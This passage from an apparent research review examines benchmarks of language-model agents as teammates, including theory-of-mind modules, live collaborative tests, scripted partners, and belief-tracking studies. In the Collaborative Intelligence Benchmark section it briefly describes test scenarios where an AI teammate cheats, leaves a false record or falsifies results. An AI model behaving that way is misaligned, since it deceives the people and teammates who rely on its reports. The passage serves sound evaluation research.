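The researchers compared versions of the agent with and without a theory-of-mind module. The module periodically read the history of the game and wrote a short description of the person's habits and how the agent should adapt to them. According to one description, the person went for the most urgent orders and liked to prepare ingredients first, especially bread. The agent used these descriptions when planning and writing messages.

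Each of the 68 people in the analysis played three games with each version, without knowing which was which. They were in four groups that differed in who could send messages. The table shows each group's average best score.

| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Only the person | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Only the agent | 168.53 | 169.71 |
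| Neither | 177.22 | 180.83 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores. Across all participants, the average scores with and without it were within a quarter of a point of each other. Participants did agree more strongly that the agent understood them when it had the module. Feeling understood is worth measuring for its own sake, but it can increase without the team's score improving.

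The analysis used each person's best of three games with each version, so it could have missed some benefits. If the module mostly prevented bad games, the best scores would hardly change.

In an earlier check, the agent played with a fixed, rule-based partner instead of a person. It averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but each version played only ten games and the scores varied widely. The difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because a fixed partner can't adapt, so only the agent can adjust. People adjust to their partners, which could make up for an agent that doesn't.

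The module also described what a person tends to do, rather than predicting their next action, and it ran only every 75 steps in a 500-step game. Such a description can help with dividing up the work, but the agent can't learn from it that the person is reaching for the lettuce right now. The experiment compared using a description with using none, so it doesn't show whether more accurate descriptions would have helped more.

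### Drawing the right conclusion and acting on it

An agent can fail its partner by wrongly predicting what they will do, or by predicting it correctly and not using the prediction. Suppose an agent in the kitchen correctly states that the person is about to cook the beef, then goes to cook the beef itself. Another agent leaves the pan empty because it wrongly expects the person to cook the beef. Both teams lose time, but the first agent needs to learn how to respond to what it knows, while the second needs better predictions.

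Several researchers have argued for testing the two abilities separately. *SimpleToM* (2026), by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, reports that language models are better at inferring people's mental states when asked directly than at applying those inferences when the question only implies they are needed. Riemer and colleagues similarly distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting to them). A next-action test measures the literal kind, so a model could do very well on it and still fail to adapt to its teammates, like the first agent in the kitchen.

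In the household experiment, DeepSeek looks more like the second agent. The more accurate its robot's predictions were, the less the pair lost by having to make them:

| What the agents shared | Robot's accuracy (lenient scoring) | Drop in success from required prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.9% | 7.1 points |
| Object knowledge | 37.1% | 6.6 points |
| Partner's state | 43.8% | 5.2 points |
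| Both | 49.0% | 2.4 points |

This pattern would arise if the agents acted on their predictions and did worse when these were wrong. But the shared information may also have reduced the damage directly, for example by letting an agent see that a job was still undone. Gemini's results fit the pattern only loosely, and the two Llama models' results don't fit it at all.

To test whether wrong predictions caused the drop in success, researchers could make the partner commit to its next action in advance and tell the other agent what it will be. If success improves, the agents can use correct predictions, and the wrong ones caused the earlier drop. If success still falls, either the agents can't use even correct information about their partner, or the longer prompt lowers success.

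*Observe, Share, or Predict?* reports that in earlier work with the same household tasks, pairs could work more efficiently when a central planner controlled both agents, which gave each access to the other's intentions. This suggests that knowing a partner's intentions is useful. But the gain may not come from that knowledge alone, because a central planner can also assign the work.

### When prediction helps

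The strongest evidence for prediction comes from using models that imitate people as practice partners for other agents. An imitator's mistakes do little harm because they happen in training, where the learning agent has many games to discover what works. When the agent later plays with a real person, it no longer depends on correctly guessing that person's next move.

An agent that must write a prediction before every action has no such protection, since any wrong prediction can directly affect its plan. It must also predict when there is little to gain, such as when the two agents are in different rooms handling different objects. The household results are evidence against requiring a prediction before every action, at least for models of that strength.

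*Observe, Share, or Predict?* recommends that household robots instead treat a prediction as a hypothesis to check. A robot that expects a person to take the last plate would look at the table before deciding that the job is done. Checking takes time, so it is most worthwhile when the robot can look quickly and a wrong guess would leave work undone. The household agents could not ask each other about their plans, and no version of the experiment required them to check a prediction before acting on it.

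## Tests in which the agent works with a partner

An agent that is uncertain about its prediction can often ask its partner, but it can't do this in a test that uses recorded histories. Such a test therefore can't show whether the agent asks clear questions or makes use of the answers. In a live test, researchers can see whether it asks at the right time, helps without being told to, repairs misunderstandings and changes its plans when its partner does something it didn't predict.

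A record also contains the results of good decisions that the model didn't make. Suppose a Guide suspects that the maps differ and asks the Follower to list the landmarks near the pyramid. A model predicting the Guide's next message sees that list in the history, but a model acting as the Guide gets the list only if it asks for it.

### Eight kinds of trouble

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 language models on 240 live tasks, which it calls the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark. Each task puts the model in a team of two to five members and presents a problem in the teamwork. The benchmark covers eight dimensions of teamwork, with 30 tasks for each. The table gives the range of scores, out of 100, for five leading models: Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus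 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

| Dimension | What goes wrong | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Handling conflict | A teammate insists on a worse deal and threatens to leave | 8–30 |
| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 37–56 |
| Taking initiative | The team needs something that is nobody's job | 54–87 |
| Taking over | A weaker model has cheated or left a false record | 64–98 |
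| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem | 67–94 |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate doesn't realise that a fact matters | 74–94 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 93–98 |
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate hides or falsifies a result | 100 |

Each task has three versions. In the first, the model works alone with all the facts. In the second, it works in a team where nothing goes wrong, and in the third, the problem arises. The 18 models scored between 65 and 98 in the second version. Their scores in the third were lower by between 20.2 points (Gemini 4 Argon) and 46.6 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro). Argon had the best overall score in the third version, 76.6, which rose to 82.2 when it could reason for longer.

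A task counts towards a model's score only if the model solved it alone, so a model doesn't lose points as a teammate for code it can't write at all. Each model is therefore scored on a different set of tasks, from 129 for the weakest model to 238 for GPT-6 Astra. When Wu and colleagues estimated how each model would have done on the excluded tasks, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

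The rule does not fully remove the effect of general capability on the scores. Across 17 of the models, the overall score correlates at 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public measure of general capability. Much of that correlation comes from comparing very weak models with very strong ones. Among the six models with the highest teamwork scores, the correlation is −0.52, though six models are too few to distinguish this from no relation. Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are within a point of each other on the index, but Argon scores 11 points higher as a teammate. This comparison is imperfect because the index uses each model's highest reasoning setting and the teamwork scores use the lightest one available.

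### A negotiation over firewood

One of the conflict tasks comes from CaSiNo, a set of campsite negotiations between people. Two groups must divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. The model leads one group and is told that the goal is the highest combined score for both groups. A package of firewood is worth 5 points to the model's group, water 4 and food 3. For the neighbouring group, water is worth 5, firewood 4 and food 3. The combined score is highest when the model's group takes all the firewood and the neighbouring group takes all the water. Food is worth the same to both, so either group can have it.

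The neighbour opens with a line that a real participant typed, claiming all the water and firewood for a sick grandfather. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 asked what the neighbour valued, worked out the best division and offered the neighbour all the food and water. The neighbour instead demanded one firewood, two waters and all the food, and threatened to walk away. Opus agreed to this.

| Outcome | Opus's group | Neighbour's group | Total |
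|---|---|---|---|
| Opus's offer | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| Neighbour's demand | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| No deal | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The neighbour's demand was worse for both groups, and the neighbour was scripted to accept Opus's offer if Opus repeated it. Opus gave in instead and scored 0. A model scores 1 for reaching the best deal and 0.5 for holding firm without reaching it.

The real negotiation provides the situation and some of the neighbour's lines, but the model doesn't have to reproduce what the participants did. Of the 13 pairs behind the public tasks from CaSiNo and *Deal or No Deal?*, only one reached the best total, partly because each person was bargaining for their own points, so a model that imitated them perfectly would nearly always fail. Other tasks come from accident reports. One is about a 1978 airliner whose captain concentrated on a landing-gear problem while the fuel ran low. To pass,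 the model has to get the captain to start the approach in time, whereas a next-action test on the same record would reward the model for predicting the delay.

However, giving Opus no credit for 37 points out of 39 is harsh, because it couldn't know that the threat was a bluff. If $p$ is the probability that the neighbour really walks away, the expected total from repeating the offer is

$$39(1-p) + 10p = 39 - 29p$$

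This is higher than 37 only if $p$ is below about 7%, so accepting the demand was better for the team unless Opus was at least 93% sure that the neighbour would stay.

The same is true to some extent of the conflict tasks as a whole. Deals that models made by giving in were worth 93% of the best possible total on average. When models held firm without getting the best deal, about a quarter of the runs ended with no deal, and the deals in the other runs were worth 90%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that giving in loses the team only a few points, but they keep their scoring because they want to know whether a model yields to pressure. The conflict score is therefore better evidence of firmness than of benefit to the team. Leaving it out narrows the gap between Argon and Fable only from 11 points to 10.

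### Seeing a problem and dealing with it

In a live test, researchers can look for the point at which a failure began. In 45% of the 5,094 failed runs, the model had already written something that showed it recognised the problem. Among the five leading models, the share was 62%. In the conflict tasks, these five asked about the neighbour's needs in 99% of runs but accepted the neighbour's worse offer in 81%. Opus had worked out what the neighbour wanted before it gave in, so a test of whether it understood its partner would probably have missed this failure.

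Failures to take the initiative usually began earlier. Models showed they had recognised the need in only 12% of these failures. In one task, the model is a buyer at a university, and a supplier emails the team that prices will rise by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has an £18,640 order with the same supplier planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra looked through the team's queue, found the order and placed it early. Opus read the supplier's notice four times but protected only its own orders.

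A test based on recorded history would struggle to detect this. If the record showed the buyer opening the queue and finding the order, the model would not need to notice the order on its own.

Noticing needs also depends on thoroughness, which isn't specific to teamwork. When Kimi K3.1 Pro reasoned for longer, its initiative score fell by about 26 points. It used its tools 54 times per run instead of 89, so it read less of the team's shared workspace and missed the needs it was supposed to find.

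### Scripted teammates and their judges

The teammate who causes the trouble follows a script. Before each of this teammate's lines, two language models label the latest message from the model under test, for example as complying, challenging or hedging, and a third chooses the label if they differ. The label determines the teammate's next line. The other teammates are language models that write without a script. Code checks the final result, for instance by running hidden tests on a program.

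Scripts put every model under the same pressure, as an actor does in a psychology experiment, but they fix in advance which response will work. One task is based on the loss of a cargo ship in a hurricane. A junior officer has plotted the storm's path but is afraid to wake the captain, who told him off the last time he called about the weather. He shares his plot only if the model takes on part of the responsibility for the call. Opus passed by offering to make the call with him and take any blame. Qwen 3.7 Max failed after giving him sensible reasons to call, though a real officer might have found them convincing.

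The judges can also mislabel a message and send the script down the wrong branch. The first two judges agreed on 81% of about 51,000 messages. People labelled 40 messages without seeing the judges' labels and chose the same label for 33. In two of the other seven, the judges' label made the scripted teammate give way and the model then passed, although it had only come close to the required behaviour, for example by hinting instead of asking a question.

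The first two judges are Claude models, so they might favour other Claude models. Wu and colleagues had four models from other developers label 184 messages and found no sign of favouritism. But this check could reliably detect favouritism only if the judges were too lenient on about 19% or more of the Claude models' messages.

These checks assess whether the benchmark measures its eight dimensions consistently. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether its scores predict how much a model contributes to other teams, and they say this must be done before anyone uses the scores to choose models for a team.

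### Working with real users

The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has no human participants. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao and colleagues had 99 people work with an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The users had relevant expertise or a practical need for the result. Over 150 sessions, they planned trips, wrote related-work sections and analysed data with the agent. Three of the researchers then looked for 26 types of failure in these sessions and in 150 sessions with simulated users. The table shows the share of sessions with each broad kind of failure.

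| Kind of failure | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 65% | 80% |
| Situational awareness | 40% | 47% |
| Planning | 39% | 43% |
| Awareness of tools and limits | 28% | 13% |
| Adapting to the user's preferences | 16% | 11% |

In typical communication failures, the agent worked without telling the user what was happening or didn't say that it had finished a task. Failures of situational awareness included asking for information that the user had already given. The percentages may well be lower for newer agents, but a test that only covers predicting a person's next action can't detect failures of this kind.

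They are also hard to see in the finished work. Every session with a real user produced a result, while the same kind of agent delivered a travel plan in only 73.5% of sessions with simulated users. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the real users, who made sure the task got done. The 30-step limit on simulated sessions may also have contributed. Either way, a capable partner can make up for a poor agent, so a live test that scores only the team's result can overrate the agent.

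In 86% of travel-planning sessions, 74% of data-analysis sessions and 66% of writing sessions, users preferred the joint result to one that an agent had produced alone. But users had just helped make the joint result, and the agent that worked alone had only their first request to work from. The figures are therefore clearer evidence of the value of letting users contribute than of the agent's skill as a partner.

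A live score also depends partly on the interface through which the partners work. In a further experiment, professional travel planners and data analysts used the same agent in two versions of the system. One version let either partner act at any time, and the other made them take turns. In both professions, 70% preferred the version without turns. For data analysis, average satisfaction was 4.25 out of 5 without turns and 3.55 with them.

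### Scoring each step in a shared kitchen

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured what each agent contributed to a shared task. Two language-model agents, a chef and an assistant, work in separate halves of a kitchen and pass ingredients over a counter. Only one knows the recipe, and neither can reach everything it needs, so they have to cooperate.

The researchers wrote out the correct sequences of actions for all 30 dishes. They compare an agent's actions with a correct sequence using

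$$\text{TES} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)D}{m+\beta^2 n}$$

TES stands for trajectory efficiency score. $m$ is the number of actions in the correct sequence, $n$ is the number the agent has taken, and $D$ is the largest number of the agent's actions that match the sequence in the right order. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for unnecessary actions. If a dish has several correct sequences, the agent gets the score for the one it matches best.

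Suppose the assistant has to pick up an apple, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the slices and put them on the counter. It has done the first two steps, so $m = 5$, $n = 2$ and $D = 2$. With $\beta = 1$, its score is 4/7, or 0.57. The chef can now ask for a useful action or a useless one:

| The chef's request | $n$ | $D$ | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the apple | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.18 |
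| Fetch a second apple | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.07 |

A request counts as correct if it would raise the partner's score. The chef's initiating capability is the share of required requests that it gets right, and the assistant's responding capability is the share of required responses that it gets right. The two figures help show whether a dish failed because the chef asked for the wrong thing or because the assistant did the wrong thing.

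Like a next-action test, this method compares an agent's behaviour with stored answers. But these answers are correct ways of doing the task, not one person's choices, and the agent has to carry on from its own mistakes. The method works because recipes are rigid enough for researchers to list every correct sequence of steps, which would be impossible for all the sensible conversations about a misplaced bridge.

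Pairs of GPT-4o agents completed 94% of the simplest dishes but 4% of the hardest. The hardest dishes require more exchanges between the agents, but they are also longer tasks, so difficulty cooperating may not fully explain the drop. All ten models in the study are from 2024 or earlier.

### Agents on both sides of the Map Task

*CollabSim*, which shares some authors with ALMANAC, is a framework for live tests in which every team member is a language model. One of its four tasks is the Map Task. Chen and colleagues can change the agents' working conditions, which is impossible with a finished record. When they limited messages to six words, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents needed 43 messages instead of 12. Route accuracy barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.55, so nobody could have detected the extra effort from the finished drawing alone.

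The researchers also asked the agents, after every action, what they thought was happening and how confident they were. Their confidence was a poor indicator of success. In one condition, pairs of Llama-4 agents reported an average confidence of 0.95 but had a route accuracy of 0.05. In one session, a Llama-4 Guide sent the Follower towards a stone wall without checking that the Follower could identify it.

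The live view of the canvas made a large difference to some pairs. GPT-5.5's route accuracy was 0.98 with it and 0.52 without, but ALMANAC's human pairs did about equally well either way. The agents may have made better use of the view, or people may have made up for its absence by asking more questions. The two studies may also have used different maps.

It is unclear how many sessions each CollabSim figure is averaged over. In another task, groups of three agents vote for a candidate, and the reported accuracies are all 0, 33, 67 or 100%, the only values a single group could produce. Small differences between the models therefore mean little.

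### Cost, repeatability and realism

The main practical difference between these tests is the kind of partner, if any, that responds to the model.

| Partner | Example | What each new model requires | Same situations for every model? | How the partner reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded history) | ALMANAC | One answer per question | Yes | As a person did, but to somebody else |
| Scripted | Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark | Full sessions, other teammates and judges | Largely | With prepared lines |
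| Language model | CollabSim, Collab-Overcooked | Full sessions with a second agent | No | Flexibly, but perhaps unlike a person |
| Person | Collaborative Gym | People's time | No | As people do |

ALMANAC's six test sessions contain 751 actions, so testing another model takes at most 751 answers for each way of prompting it. The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark requires about a thousand runs per model, most of them conversations of several rounds. Fees for the tested model ranged from $1.80 to $662, not counting the other teammates and the judges. That is still little compared with recruiting 99 people, as Shao and colleagues did to test a single agent.

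Live results vary from run to run, but repetition can make up for much of this. In the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, three runs of the same task all gave the same verdict only 80% of the time, yet the models' overall scores correlated at 0.98 or higher between sets of runs. Repetition does not, however, make a scripted or simulated partner more realistic.

Shao and colleagues showed people pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. When people thought they could tell which was simulated, they were right 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. The unfinished travel plans suggest that a simulated user can seem human and still be less helpful than a real one.

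### Whether the two kinds of score agree

None of these four live tests includes next-action prediction scores for the same models, so they don't show whether good predictors are good partners. The Hanabi study measured both abilities, but mostly in agents that were not language models.

Three models were tested in both ALMANAC and CollabSim, which allows a rough comparison. In each cell of the table, the first number is for sessions with a live view of the canvas and the second is for sessions without it. The CollabSim paper describes its baseline condition in two conflicting ways. The table follows the paper's appendix, in which the baseline has no live view.

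| Model | Predicting the Follower's type of action (ALMANAC) | Route accuracy with a copy of itself (CollabSim) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.52 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.45 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.23 / 0.52 |

With the live view, GPT-5.5 is best at both prediction and route accuracy, but with three models, the same one would come first on both a third of the time by chance. Claude and Qwen predict almost equally well, though their route accuracies are far apart. Without the view, Qwen draws as accurately as GPT-5.5 even though it predicts less well. Three models are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out, and each pair was two copies of the same model rather than a model and a person.

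The 18 models in the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark would make a better sample, because their teamwork scores range from 19 to 77. Researchers could give all of them ALMANAC's questions at little cost. A high correlation between the two scores would not be enough to show that prediction measures teamwork, because both may simply rise with general capability. Comparing models of similar capability, such as Argon and Fable, would be more informative, because it would show whether prediction scores rank them in the same order as the live test.

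## Whether models keep track of a partner over time

A live session can fail because a single correct belief about a partner became outdated. A Guide who correctly believes that the Follower has reached the pyramid must revise that belief when the Follower moves on, and must make dozens of similar revisions before the route is finished.

Keeping track of a partner takes three abilities:

- **Inferring** the partner's state means working it out once, from the evidence so far.
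- **Updating** it means revising it when new evidence arrives, such as a question that makes no sense if the Follower is where the Guide thinks.
- **Maintaining** it means keeping it accurate through a long task in which nobody supplies the right answer along the way.

A model can be good at updating and still fail to maintain an accurate belief. Suppose it handles 95% of changes correctly and never notices its mistakes. After 20 changes, the chance that it has made no mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

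### Predicting what participants reported

In ALMANAC's second test, Chen and colleagues had the models predict the mental-state labels that participants gave their own actions. The table shows the range of accuracy for the four prompted models. In each cell, scores before the slash are for sessions where the Guide could see the canvas, and scores after it are for sessions where the Guide could not. The last column gives the average share of the most common answer in the test sessions.

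| Label | Followers | Guides | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team goal | 0.69–0.75 / 0.64–0.68 | 0.41–0.48 / 0.35–0.56 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Partner intent | 0.73–0.76 / 0.67–0.72 | 0.37–0.58 / 0.34–0.45 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| Self-reasoning | 0.55–0.60 / 0.52–0.59 | 0.23–0.31 / 0.30–0.32 | 0.47 / 0.36 |

The Followers' labels are easier to predict than the Guides'. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because Guides do more planning and monitoring that doesn't show in the record. The models are also given the action each label belongs to, which probably helps more with Followers. An erased line suggests that the Follower was repairing a mistake, but Guides only send messages, so the type of action doesn't help distinguish their labels.

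An error in the prompt may have lowered the Guides' partner-intent scores. The prompt for Guides includes the phrase "the guide thought the guide was trying to do", in which the second "guide" should be "follower". A model that took this literally would answer the wrong question. The error doesn't easily explain why the Guides' other two labels are also hard to predict.

Models are least accurate on self-reasoning for both roles. Chen and colleagues attribute this to private motives that people don't express in their messages. But participants also spread their self-reasoning answers more evenly over the options, so guessing the most common answer succeeds less often. The low scores alone therefore don't show that models are worst at inferring a person's own reasons.

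### Comparing the labels with a constant answer

Always answering that the partner "understood; on the same page" would score about 0.71 on partner intent with the live view and 0.60 without it. These figures combine Guides and Followers, so they can't be compared directly with the scores for Followers alone. If Followers gave this answer more often than Guides did, always choosing it would score higher on Followers than on both roles combined.

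Combining the models' scores for the two roles allows a fairer comparison. If Followers sent half of the messages, they took about 69% of the test actions with the live view and 72% without it. Weighting the scores accordingly gives these estimates:

| Model | Team goal | Partner intent | Self-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.47 / 0.48 |
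| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| Constant answer | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.47 / 0.36 |

With the live view, all four models score below the constant answer on partner intent, the label closest to a partner model. They would still score below it if Followers had sent 60% of the messages. Without the view, Claude scores about 4 points above the constant answer and the others are within 2 points of it. The models' clearest advantage is on self-reasoning without the view, where they beat the constant answer by 10 to 16 points.

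These estimates are rough because the published shares weight each session equally, while accuracy presumably weights each action equally. The three test sessions in each condition differ greatly, so one long and unusual session could change the true score for always giving the same answer by several points.

Accuracy also depends very little on how a model does when the partner has misunderstood, which is when a partner model is most useful. Participants reported that their partner had misunderstood in 3.5% of actions in an average test session with the live view and 3.0% without it, or about 25 of the 751 test actions. A model that missed all of them would lose only about three points of accuracy. Two models could both score 0.75 on partner intent even if one recognised every reported misunderstanding and the other recognised none.

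Recall for the "misunderstood" answer would distinguish these models, but Chen and colleagues report only accuracy for the labels. With about 25 examples from at most 12 people, recall would be imprecise, but it would still show better than accuracy whether a model detects misunderstandings.

The models also wrote a short rationale for each action in the participant's voice. Unlike the multiple-choice labels, a rationale could include where the Follower thought the bridge was. The average SBERT similarity to the participants' own rationales was 0.46 to 0.55 for Followers and 0.40 to 0.45 for Guides. These averages don't show whether the models got details like the bridge's location right, because a rationale with the wrong bridge can closely resemble one with the right bridge.

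### One step from a corrected past

ALMANAC's label test mostly measures inference. For each question, the model receives the action it has to explain and the labels the person gave to earlier actions. A wrong prediction about one action can't carry over to the next, because the next prompt includes the person's actual label.

The earlier labels also let a model simply repeat the person's last answer. People probably stay "on the same page" for several actions in a row. If a person's answer changed only once in every five actions, repeating the last one would score 0.80, more than any prompted model achieved on any label. Chen and colleagues don't report this baseline. Without it, we can't rule out that a model's accuracy comes from copying a label already in its prompt.

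The scores also aren't broken down by time, so we don't know whether the models do worse late in a session. A decline would suggest that they lose track of a long history. Steady accuracy would be weak evidence that they keep track of a partner, because the participants' labels keep correcting them.

Researchers could use the same data to test whether a model keeps track of a partner over time. They could show the model the labels for a person's first ten actions. After that, it would see only the messages and drawings, with its own earlier answers in place of the real labels. Scores after 10, 30 and 60 further actions would show how quickly its accuracy falls. The baseline would be a program that always repeats the tenth label.

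The baseline would have to change over the session, because people's answers did. Chen and colleagues report that participants' alignment on all three labels generally rose during the task, and was higher throughout when the Guide could see the canvas. A program that always answered "understood" would therefore tend to become more accurate over time without tracking anything.

This human trend comes from self-reports, so it may mean that partners came to understand each other better or only that they grew more confident. Pairs with the live view reported more alignment but drew routes no more accurately than pairs without it. Testing whether partners understood each other requires comparing what one person believes about the other with what the other person reports.

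### Questioning both players during the task

*MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) made this comparison with pairs of people playing Minecraft. Each pair had to make a particular material by mining and combining blocks. The players had different tools, and each had only part of the recipe, so they had to share knowledge and divide the work. They could type to each other and sometimes see what the other was doing.

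Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players answered three questions about whether a material had already been made, whether a player knew how to make something, and what a player was making at that moment. The researchers paired the questions, so if one player had to say what she was making, the other had to say what he thought she was making. Matching answers counted as common ground.

Over 100 games, players agreed about completed work around 80% of the time from beginning to end, presumably because they could see the results. Agreement about what the partner was currently making started at about 12% and rose to over 60%. The players seem to have become much better at following each other, though part of the rise may be because there are fewer things left to make near the end of a game.

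Bara and colleagues then trained neural networks to answer in place of one player, using that player's view of the game, the typed messages or both. The best network's agreement about the partner's current task stayed low and roughly flat throughout the game. People, by contrast, improved as they worked together over an average game of about seven minutes.

The networks were much less capable than current language models and learned from only about 60 games. Unlike the human players, they also couldn't ask their partner anything. The test set contained about 20 games with roughly four rounds of questions each, so each tenth of a game has only about eight answers per type of question. The flat line is therefore uncertain, and it is weak evidence of how models would do in 2026.

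The method is still useful because a mismatch between paired answers reveals a false belief even when both players are sure they understand each other, which ALMANAC's labels cannot do. Its main drawback is that the questions may change the behaviour they measure. A player who has to say every 75 seconds what his partner is making has a reason to keep track of it.

### Corrections that have to be repeated

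Testing a model with a live partner also lets researchers see whether a correction lasts. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve picture puzzles with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The Helper saw a target pattern of four pieces and described it by text to the Worker, who had to find those pieces in a set of 24 and place them. GPT-4.1 was the Helper for half of the people and the Worker for the rest. In half of the pairs, the Helper received pictures of the Worker's progress.

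Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more. The same pieces reappeared in new arrangements, so partners could agree on names for them and reuse what they had learned. In classic experiments with human pairs, descriptions get shorter and corrections become rarer over such a series.

Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, but they did not improve significantly from puzzle to puzzle in either condition. GPT-4.1 often kept using long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" once a shorter name would have been clear. People adapted more. For example, when GPT-4.1 was the Worker, it mentioned the pieces' identification numbers, and some people began to use those numbers in their instructions.

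Poelitz and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 often failed to update its assumptions after a correction. In their example, a person asks it to place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, it places the same piece without rotating it, and the person has to ask again. The example is ambiguous because a Worker can't see the target and can't know that the new pattern needs the same rotation, although a careful partner could have asked.

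Partners asked for clarification and corrected each other less often when the Helper could not see the Worker's progress. Earlier research on human pairs found the opposite, because people talk more to make up for what they can't see. In one exchange without the view, the person asks whether a placement is right. GPT-4.1 replies that it can't see the board and moves on to the next piece instead of asking the person to describe the board. After a reply like this, a mistake can stay in place until the end because neither partner has evidence of it.

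Only ten people took part in each combination of role and view, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. It also had no human pairs for direct comparison. Poelitz and colleagues stress that their results concern GPT-4.1 and that other models or prompts may give different results.

Misunderstandings also tend to follow one another in ordinary use. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* reports that 12% of first messages in one set of conversations were attempts to correct or rephrase an earlier request. After a message of this kind, the chance that the user's next message would be another was 30%. One misunderstanding may cause another, but some requests are harder than others and would produce several corrections anyway.

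The same researchers built Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from real users. For each message, the correct response is to ask a clarifying question, offer a follow-up question or simply answer. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23% accuracy, while choosing at random would score 33%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed but only 2% when one was. These figures imply that the models did little better than a program that never asked a question, which would score about 22%.

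Rifts measures whether a model recognises, at the start of a conversation, that it lacks information. That matters for tracking a partner because a model that never asks questions begins with guesses. But each item ends after one reply, so a high score would not show that the model would remember the user's answer twenty messages later.

### What makes an update difficult

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested several parts of belief updating separately. A language model wrote conversations of about ten turns in which a character changes a belief at a planned moment. In one, Alex wants a table at a restaurant and thinks it takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. Other models answered multiple-choice questions about what Alex believed before and after the change and when it happened.

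Six models got between 36% and 63% of all the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. They were consistently better at stating the current belief than at recalling the earlier one. Nguyen and colleagues liken this to human memory, in which recent information also interferes with older information.

A Guide also needs to remember what the Follower believed earlier. If the Follower has just realised that she went to the wrong bridge, her current belief is correct, but everything she drew before then may be wrong. A Guide who has forgotten the Follower's earlier belief will not know which part of the line to erase.

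The conversations are easier than real teamwork in one respect, because the characters signal changes of mind with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized", while a Follower who misreads a map gives no such signal. Most of the models were also small or old by late-2026 standards, and ten turns are far fewer than the hundred or so actions in a typical Map Task session.

More belief updating is not always better. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), which concerns networked robots, describes two opposite errors by a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model abandoned a belief it should have kept after a single weak report. In another case, it gave an old report that arrived late and without a timestamp as much weight as the current one. A Guide can make both mistakes, for example by treating a Follower's typo as a sign that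 she is lost, or by reading a delayed "done" as a reply to the latest instruction.

Wrong information seems harder to handle than missing information. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) tested language-model agents whose colleagues sometimes supplied evidence that didn't fit the task. This lowered accuracy by 6.0% to 78.8%, depending on the model. Several models hardly extended their conversations in response, which suggests they settled on an answer without noticing the problem. When evidence was missing, they more often asked for it. In the Map Task, a Follower who says she has no bridge therefore presents an easier problem than one who confidently goes to the wrong bridge.

 

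An agent may also correctly update its view of a partner without changing what it does. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), agents often kept to an obsolete plan after a teammate had visibly changed strategy. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *From Belief Inference to Task Action* that Claude identified every agent's beliefs in a set of scheduling problems but made the best plan in only 67.9% of them.

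### A belief that goes stale

An invented session shows which scores would detect an outdated belief. The Guide's and Follower's maps both have a suspension bridge in the west and a stone bridge in the east. The Guide can't see the canvas. A model receives the Guide's map and the messages, and after each step it must state where the Follower's line ends.

| Step | What happens | Where the line ends | Where the model places it |
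|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Guide sends the Follower to the pyramid, and she reports that she is there | Pyramid | Pyramid |
| 2 | The Guide sends her to "the bridge", meaning the suspension bridge, but she draws to the stone one and types "done" | Stone bridge | Suspension bridge |
| 3 | The Guide tells her to go down two squares, and she does | Below the stone bridge | Below the suspension bridge |
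| 4 | The Guide says that she should now be beside a lake, and she replies that she sees only a farm | Below the stone bridge | Below the suspension bridge |
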